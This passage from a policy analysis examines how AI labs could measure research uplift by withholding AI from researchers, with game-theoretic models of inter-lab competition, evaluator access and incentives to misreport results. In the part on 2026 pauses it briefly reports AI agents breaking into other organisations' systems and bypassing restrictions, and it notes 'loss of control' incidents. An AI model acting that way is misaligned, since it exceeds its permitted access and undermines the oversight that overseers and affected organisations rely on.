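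Systematic error matters more than random error in a long chain. If every link is 5% too high, four links overstate the total by 22% and sixteen overstate it by a factor of 2.2. Larger trials reduce the random error but not the systematic error.

Medical statisticians worry about a related problem called biocreep. Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients, 60% would recover untreated, and regulators accept a successor if a trial shows that it is at most ten percentage points worse. Because each trial compares a new drug only with the latest one, four successors, each five points worse than the last, could all pass, and the fourth would be no better than no treatment.

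At an AI lab, the more likely danger is a slow rise that nobody notices. With a standard error of 0.07, a trial will usually miss a 1.1-fold gain. A lab could therefore report "no significant change" for eight models in a row while uplift doubled (1.1⁸ is 2.14). Multiplying the eight estimates together would reveal the rise, since the result would be almost four standard errors from no change. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described shifting reference points as a "boiling frog" problem.

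In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses the same image for Anthropic's reports on its own models. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz called the results a modest improvement overall and doubted that judging models this way would catch a decisive change in advance. The day counts are estimates, and the teams' submissions differed, but the rise from 8.4 to 15 is easier to see when both numbers refer to work without the model.

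### The step from no AI to the first model

Chain-linking still requires measuring people without AI, because the first link compares the first model with no AI. That link can be much larger than the rest. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of thirteen models for tasks that took about 26 minutes. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and since pay per task was fixed, this is an uplift of roughly 1.8. Each further year of model progress cut task time by about 8%, an uplift of 1.09 per year. On a log scale, going from no AI to some AI equalled about seven years of later progress.

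Merali then combines the two figures to project an uplift of 2.75 five years ahead (1.813 / 0.92⁵). This may count part of the benefit of having AI twice, because the measure of model age dates the group without AI to November 2022, so the yearly gain may already include some of that benefit. The projection also assumes a constant pace of improvement.

The pace depended on the type of work. Task time fell by 10.7% a year for analysis and writing. It fell by 4.8% a year for tasks with many steps and outside tools, but that decline could be due to chance. Participants used chatbots with limited access to tools, so we can infer little about agents from these figures. The earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that 300 translators worked 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, about twice the effect in the later trial. If a lab measures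 one link on coding and the next on data analysis, it therefore can't validly chain the results.

### Which questions this design answers

Withholding only the newest model suits a lab that wants to know whether progress between generations is speeding up. If task times vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, the lab needs about 310 tasks, half of them done with the older model, to estimate the newest model's gain with a standard error of 0.07. At a gain of 1.2, the extra work equals about 31 tasks. To get the same precision by subtracting two quarterly estimates of uplift against no AI, the lab would need about 630 tasks every quarter, half of them done without AI. At an uplift of 2.07, the extra work would equal about 340 tasks a quarter.

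Errors that affect both models equally also cancel out. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. If AI-written code is twice as long as it needs to be, all three figures are far too high, but the growth from one quarter to the next (2.3 times, then 1.4 times) hardly changes.

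The lab must express each gain per month, because the time between models varies. A gain of 1.2 every three months compounds to 2.07 a year, and the same gain every two months compounds to 2.99. The lab must also include models that it never released. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still claim that the pace hasn't changed apart from a jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. With two links that have standard errors of 0.07, a lab would reliably detect a change only if the gain rose from 1.2 to about 1.6, so it needs several links to detect a moderate acceleration.

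Researchers may gain little from a new model even if the model itself has improved a lot. In Merali's later trial, the strongest models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks, but people using them scored about 4.3, the same as people using weak models.

Chaining is a poor way to measure the total effect of AI on a lab's work, which a threshold like Anthropic's depends on. The four links in the example take about 1,250 tasks in total and give a standard error of 0.14. Comparing the newest model directly with no AI gives the same precision with about 80 tasks, half of them done without AI, and the estimate can't drift.

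### A mixed program

A lab that wants both answers can frequently withhold the newest model and occasionally withhold all AI. Suppose the group of 200 researchers gets four new models a year. When each one arrives, a random quarter of the group keeps the old model for two four-week blocks, which gives each link a standard error of about 0.07. Twice a year, outside those periods, 20 people work without any AI for one block. Each block without AI measures uplift with a standard error of about 0.15, nearly as precise as a chain of four links.

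If each new model is 1.2 times as good as the last, the mild part reduces the group's yearly output by about 2.6%. At an uplift of 12, the full part reduces it by another 1.4%, for a total of 4%. Withholding all AI from 20 people in every block of the year would reduce it by 9%.

The lab can also use the full blocks to check the chained estimate. Suppose a full block in January finds an uplift of 4, and the next two models each multiply it by 1.2, so the chain predicts 5.8 in July. If the July block finds 4.5, chance could easily explain the gap, since a single pair of blocks can reliably detect only a disagreement of about twofold. But a consistent bias accumulates faster than random error, so after three years and twelve links the lab could detect a bias of about 8% per link. The lab should base any claim about its total uplift over working without AI on the latest full block, and restart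 the chain from there.

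## Whether a program can survive competition between labs

A lab that could run a good withholding program might still drop it, because its rivals would be working at full speed. This argument has three premises: withholding AI slows a lab, the delay helps its competitors, and no lab will accept a loss for long without getting something in return. If all three are true, most labs will never start such a program, and those that do will soon stop.

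Withholding AI tools slows a lab only slightly. On Cotra's assumptions, a lab with an uplift of 4 that withholds AI for 10% of research time falls about a week behind each year. Whether that is too much depends on what the lab loses to its rivals in that week and what it gains from knowing its uplift.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two equal labs each decide once a year whether to run a program. A lab that runs one gains *b*, the value of knowing its own uplift. Each day of delay costs the lab *e* because its income arrives later, whatever the rival does. The lab also loses *r* per day of delay in customers and staff who go to the rival, and the rival gains the same amount. Withholding AI for a share *f* of research time delays the lab by about 70 × *f* days a year, or seven days at 10%.

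Running the program instead of stopping it changes the lab's payoff by

*b* − 70*f* × (*e* + *r*).

This formula does not include the rival's decision, so running a program changes a lab's payoff by the same amount whether or not the rival runs one. The lab gives up a possible lead in the first case and falls behind in the second. The table shows the payoffs for invented figures: *b* is $20 million, *e* is $1 million a day, *r* is $4 million a day, and both programs withhold AI 10% of the time.

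| | Lab B runs a program | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A runs a program | A +$13 million, B +$13 million | A −$15 million, B +$28 million |
| Lab A stops | A +$28 million, B −$15 million | 0 for both |

Each lab does better by stopping, whether or not the other continues. Both therefore stop and get nothing, although each would have gained $13 million if both had continued. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

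If each lab withholds AI only 2% of the time, the delay is 1.4 days, and running a program becomes the better choice for Lab A whatever Lab B does. If Lab B runs a program, Lab A gets $18.6 million by running its own and $5.6 million by stopping. If Lab B has none, Lab A gets $13 million by running one and nothing by stopping. Running is the better choice when *f* is below *b* / (70 × (*e* + *r*)), and two labs together gain from their programs as long as *f* is below *b* / (70 × *e*).

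| Benefit of knowing the uplift | A lab runs the program alone if it withholds less than | Both labs gain if both withhold less than |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.4% of time | 7% of time |
| $10 million | 2.9% | 14% |
| $20 million | 5.7% | 29% |

The competition argument applies between the two limits, where each lab does best by stopping even though both would gain from continuing. Giving 20 of 200 researchers two AI-free blocks a year takes up about 1.5% of research time, so on these figures a lab would run that program alone if the result were worth $10 million to it.

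The weakest assumption is that every day of delay costs the same. A lab will put a far higher price on a day if it believes that whoever first builds a self-improving AI will win everything. If *r* is $50 million and the benefit is $10 million, the lab would withhold AI for at most 0.3% of its time, or about half a person in a group of 200.

Labs also face the same decision every year, which gives them a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose two labs agree to withhold AI 10% of the time, and each will stop for good if it finds that the other has stopped. A lab that secretly stops gets $28 million that year instead of $13 million, and nothing once the other finds out. Ignoring interest, keeping the agreement pays better if the race has at least a 54% chance each year of continuing for another year. If cheating takes two years to discover, the chance must be at least 73%. Agreements are therefore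 easier to keep when labs can detect cheating quickly, and harder when they think the race is nearly over. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people, less than a year away. A lab that believed this would expect to gain little from future cooperation.

### What labs have done under competition

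Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 supports the argument. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic thus made the third premise company policy, since it would accept the loss from pausing only if its lead were large enough.

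Labs also worry that what they publish will help rivals, which is partly why Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

But both companies slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and shelved a release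 planned for October.

These pauses are weaker evidence that a withholding program could survive competition than they seem. They followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems or bypassed restrictions, so the companies were avoiding further harm, and probably blame, whereas a lab that withholds AI from its researchers avoids no immediate danger.

Anthropic's latest delay is closer to the case, because no incident forced it. In late November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei denied that a security incident caused the delay and said Anthropic would extend it if its security work was not good enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic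 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

A program that withholds AI for 10% of research time would delay a lab by about six weeks over six years. The blog post *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on Freedom Bunker, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At least one rival did not wait, since the post also says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

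Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic's share filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. New products still appeared on schedule, and the share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index fund purchases may explain part of the rise. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Mynavi News adds that small-scale research continues during the delay.

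Amodei's own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) challenges the premise that a lab gets nothing in return for such losses. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. In the game, this reputation raises *b* for the lab that goes first, and that lab loses its disadvantage once rivals imitate it. A withholding program might earn less goodwill than other safety measures, because some recruits would dislike going a month without their tools.

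### A waiting period that could become a trial

Anthropic has also begun to withhold AI in a limited way. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

He is therefore asking all companies to wait four to six times as long as his own will wait alone. The game predicts this pattern, because a company can wait longer without falling behind if its rivals wait too. But caution about an untested rule would explain the difference equally well, and Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic may extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations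 of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only twelve weeks.

Anthropic's wait before capabilities researchers can use a new model currently applies to all of them at once, so there is no comparison group for measuring the model's effect. Anthropic could turn the wait into a trial by ending it for a random half of those researchers on day 15 and for the rest on day 43. If the new model makes people 1.2 times as fast, the extra four weeks would reduce the whole group's annual output by about 0.6% for each new model. Researchers who wanted the model early could relabel their work as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides which work qualifies. To prevent relabeling, the lab would have to classify projects before randomly assigning researchers.

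### Features that technology firms withhold for years

Technology firms have long accepted a small, permanent loss to measure what a product feature does. They keep a random group of users, called a holdout, without the feature for months or years while everybody else has it. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used a nine-year-old holdout at Facebook, a random 0.5% of users who never see advertisements. Huang, Reiley and Riabov describe in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018) how the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements that nearly 35 million listeners heard over 21 months.

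Facebook earns most of its money from advertising and competes for it with other large firms, yet it gave up the income from one user in 200, year after year. If the competition argument held in its general form, Facebook would have stopped. Its case fits the game's prediction for small shares, because the holdout costs little and the result bears on how many advertisements to show, a decision the company makes continually.

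A lab can't use percentages as small as those in these holdouts. Half a percent of Facebook's users is more than ten million people, but half a percent of 200 researchers is one person. Researchers may also ask their managers for the withheld tools, a problem Facebook doesn't face when it withholds advertisements. Microsoft ended its Copilot restriction early, after developers without the tool had begun to ask for it, which suggests that pressure from a company's own staff may end a program sooner than pressure from rivals.

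### Agreements between labs

If a lab wants a program too large to run alone, the most direct solution is for all labs to withhold AI for the same share of time in the same weeks. Then no lab gains a lead from another's program, and each lab's payoff is the $13 million in the table.

Labs that withhold AI for the same share of time do not lose the same share of output, however. A lab with an uplift of 12 that withholds AI for 10% of the time loses 9.2% of its output, while a lab with an uplift of 2 loses 5%. The losses would be equal if the first lab withheld AI for only 5.5% of the time. But a rule that let labs with higher uplifts withhold AI for less time would reward labs for exaggerating their uplift, so requiring the same share of time from every lab is probably better, despite the unfairness.

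A lab could cheat without hiding its AI use. It could fill its AI-free group with people who were on leave or whose work mattered little, or exempt its best researchers as urgent cases. An outsider who drew the names from a full staff list and closed the list of exemptions beforehand would notice both. Secret use of AI on the lab's own systems would show up in the logs. A lab that controls its logs could alter them, but an outside evaluator with access to billing and computing records could check the logs against those records.

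Competing companies may also break competition law if they agree to work more slowly. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. An agreement to run the same measurement, with a small slowdown as a side effect, might be easier to defend than an agreement about pace.

Labs in other countries might not join. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for this without an international agreement. That objection has much less force against a withholding program, because if the lead is six months, a program that slows American labs by a week a year would take 26 years to use it up.

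Pooled reporting requires less cooperation. Each lab runs its own program and confidentially sends its estimate to a government office or another trusted body, which publishes only an average. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting on the automation of AI research, possibly as industry-wide totals. The measures they consider most promising for such reporting are AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subversion, the distribution of computing power and the share of spending that goes to capital. They do not include trials that compare people and AI among these measures.

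If only a few labs pool their figures, the average hides little. When three labs average 5, a lab whose own figure is 3 can work out that the other two average 6. With two labs, each can work out the other's figure exactly. Pooling also doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each lab still bears its own delay. It only removes the fear that a published figure will help rivals or alarm the public.

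Pooled reports are the easiest to falsify, because a lab could invent its estimate or run a trial too small to find anything. The office could discourage this by requiring labs to submit the time recorded for every task and checking a random sample against their records. It could also share the average only with labs that contribute to it, so a lab couldn't learn from the others' programs without running its own.

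### Trials run by outsiders

An outside body could run the whole trial. It would draw the names, keep the list of assignments, hire the raters and publish the result. Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by mid-October. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. METR has a stronger position than it did when it assessed Anthropic's speed. In that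 case, Mowshowitz writes, METR could respond to redactions of its roughly 100-page report only by disclosing that they existed and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

This access would provide much of what a withholding trial needs, since the trial requires staff lists, tool logs and registered tasks but no model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that compute and training information is too sensitive to publish, but an estimate of uplift reveals neither.

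OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but says that it does not meet Altman's promise.

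A lab that chose which staff outsiders could meet would ruin a randomized trial, because it could offer only those whose results it expected to like. The tasks that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists for the four organisations also concern the models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards, not the speed of its research.

Outside bodies have too few people to run many trials. When METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A trial needs less interpretation than an investigation, but somebody still has to rate the work.

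The lab hosting a trial can end the arrangement, delay access or redact the result. CNA reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because the labs choose them. If each trial were registered publicly with a start date and a publication date, outsiders could notice if a lab suppressed a result. Anthropic's promise of a report on its own speed shows why the publication date matters. According to ETV Bharat, its co-founder McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the report would come "in the coming weeks" and would say where the company stood against its scaling policy. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. But when The Straits Times covered Amodei's essay at the end of the month, it still used METR's figure for the company's speed. Because Anthropic set no exact date, nobody can say when the report became late.

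### A legal duty

A law requiring every frontier lab to run a withholding program would remove the disadvantage of going first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

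Existing rules in California, New York and the European Union do not go that far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A lab could include its uplift in such a summary but doesn't have to measure it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concerns safety plans and incidents. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models mentions studies of human uplift as one way to evaluate a model. Those studies would test how much a model helps people do dangerous things, and the code largely lets developers choose their own methods.

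The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could check how a lab measures its own speed, but neither company describes the accord as requiring labs to measure it.

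Amodei's proposed law would not require one either. Its five principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. But the waiting period would need a test of whether a new model is a large enough advance to trigger it, and one option is to measure how much the model speeds up researchers.

How well a legal duty to run trials worked would depend on its details. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a company would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but treats its separate scaling policy as the real one. If the duty to run trials were vague, a lab could test five people on easy tasks, withhold only the newest coding agent and truthfully report that it found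 no significant effect.

The law would therefore have to state which tools the lab withholds, what kinds of work the trial covers and how precise the estimate must be. A standard error of 0.15 on the log scale would be a reasonable minimum, since one block with 20 AI-free people in a group of 200 achieves it. Small labs would find this harder. A lab with 40 researchers would have to withhold AI from half of them in each of two four-week blocks to get about the same precision, because its comparison group is much smaller. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to Amodei's proposals on the grounds that rules only the largest labs can afford would protect those labs from competition. Small labs could meet the requirement by pooling their results.

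Regulators could detect cheating by inspecting records, and employees could report it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and a similar protection could cover those who report falsified trials. The Indian Express reported that President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, so a US federal duty looks unlikely soon.

### Reasons to report a high or a low number

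Labs have reasons to want both high and low estimates of uplift. A high estimate helps sell the product, impress investors and attract researchers. It also strengthens the case for regulation, which Anthropic's leaders want. A low estimate keeps the company below its own threshold for adding expensive safeguards, so it can put them off. It also gives regulators less reason to act.

Anthropic's statements in 2026 are consistent with both kinds of pressure, but they don't prove that either affected the figures. In August it said it was below its threshold, which METR later questioned. In November, shortly before its shares began trading, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Uncertainty alone could explain the August statement, since METR was also unsure. Companies have a reason to disclose risks in a prospectus, because investors can sue over those they leave out.

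A lab can also choose not to measure its uplift, which leaves it with no records of a dangerous speed-up that could be embarrassing in court or before a legislature. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. Voluntary programs are therefore likely to be most common among labs that expect acceptable results, which would bias any industry average.

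A lab can shape its result without falsifying data. Suppose the true uplift is 4 and a lab runs four trials, each with a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale. If it publishes only the lowest estimate, it will report about 3.4 on average, and if only the highest, about 4.7. The choice of which tools to withhold can matter far more, since banning only autonomous agents shows a much smaller effect than banning every coding tool. So requiring labs to publish every result is not enough. They also have to fix the banned tools, the outcome and the dates before random assignment, and someone outside the lab has to hold a copy of that plan.

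A lab could also skew its result by choosing when to run its AI-free block. It could get a low figure by running the block just before it released a new model internally, or a high one by waiting until staff had learned to use the model. The outside body could prevent this by picking the month at random.

These temptations grow stronger when the estimate has consequences. If a regulator imposed security requirements at an uplift of 10, many labs would report estimates just below 10. Keeping reports confidential removes the reason to exaggerate for investors but not the reason to understate for the regulator. One remedy is to tie the requirements to several measures, such as uplift, benchmark trends and computing records, because a lab would then have to distort all of them in the same direction. Another is to make the penalty for concealment heavier than the burden of the requirements that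 follow a high result. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a lab can choose a trial that gives a misleading impression without making any false statement.
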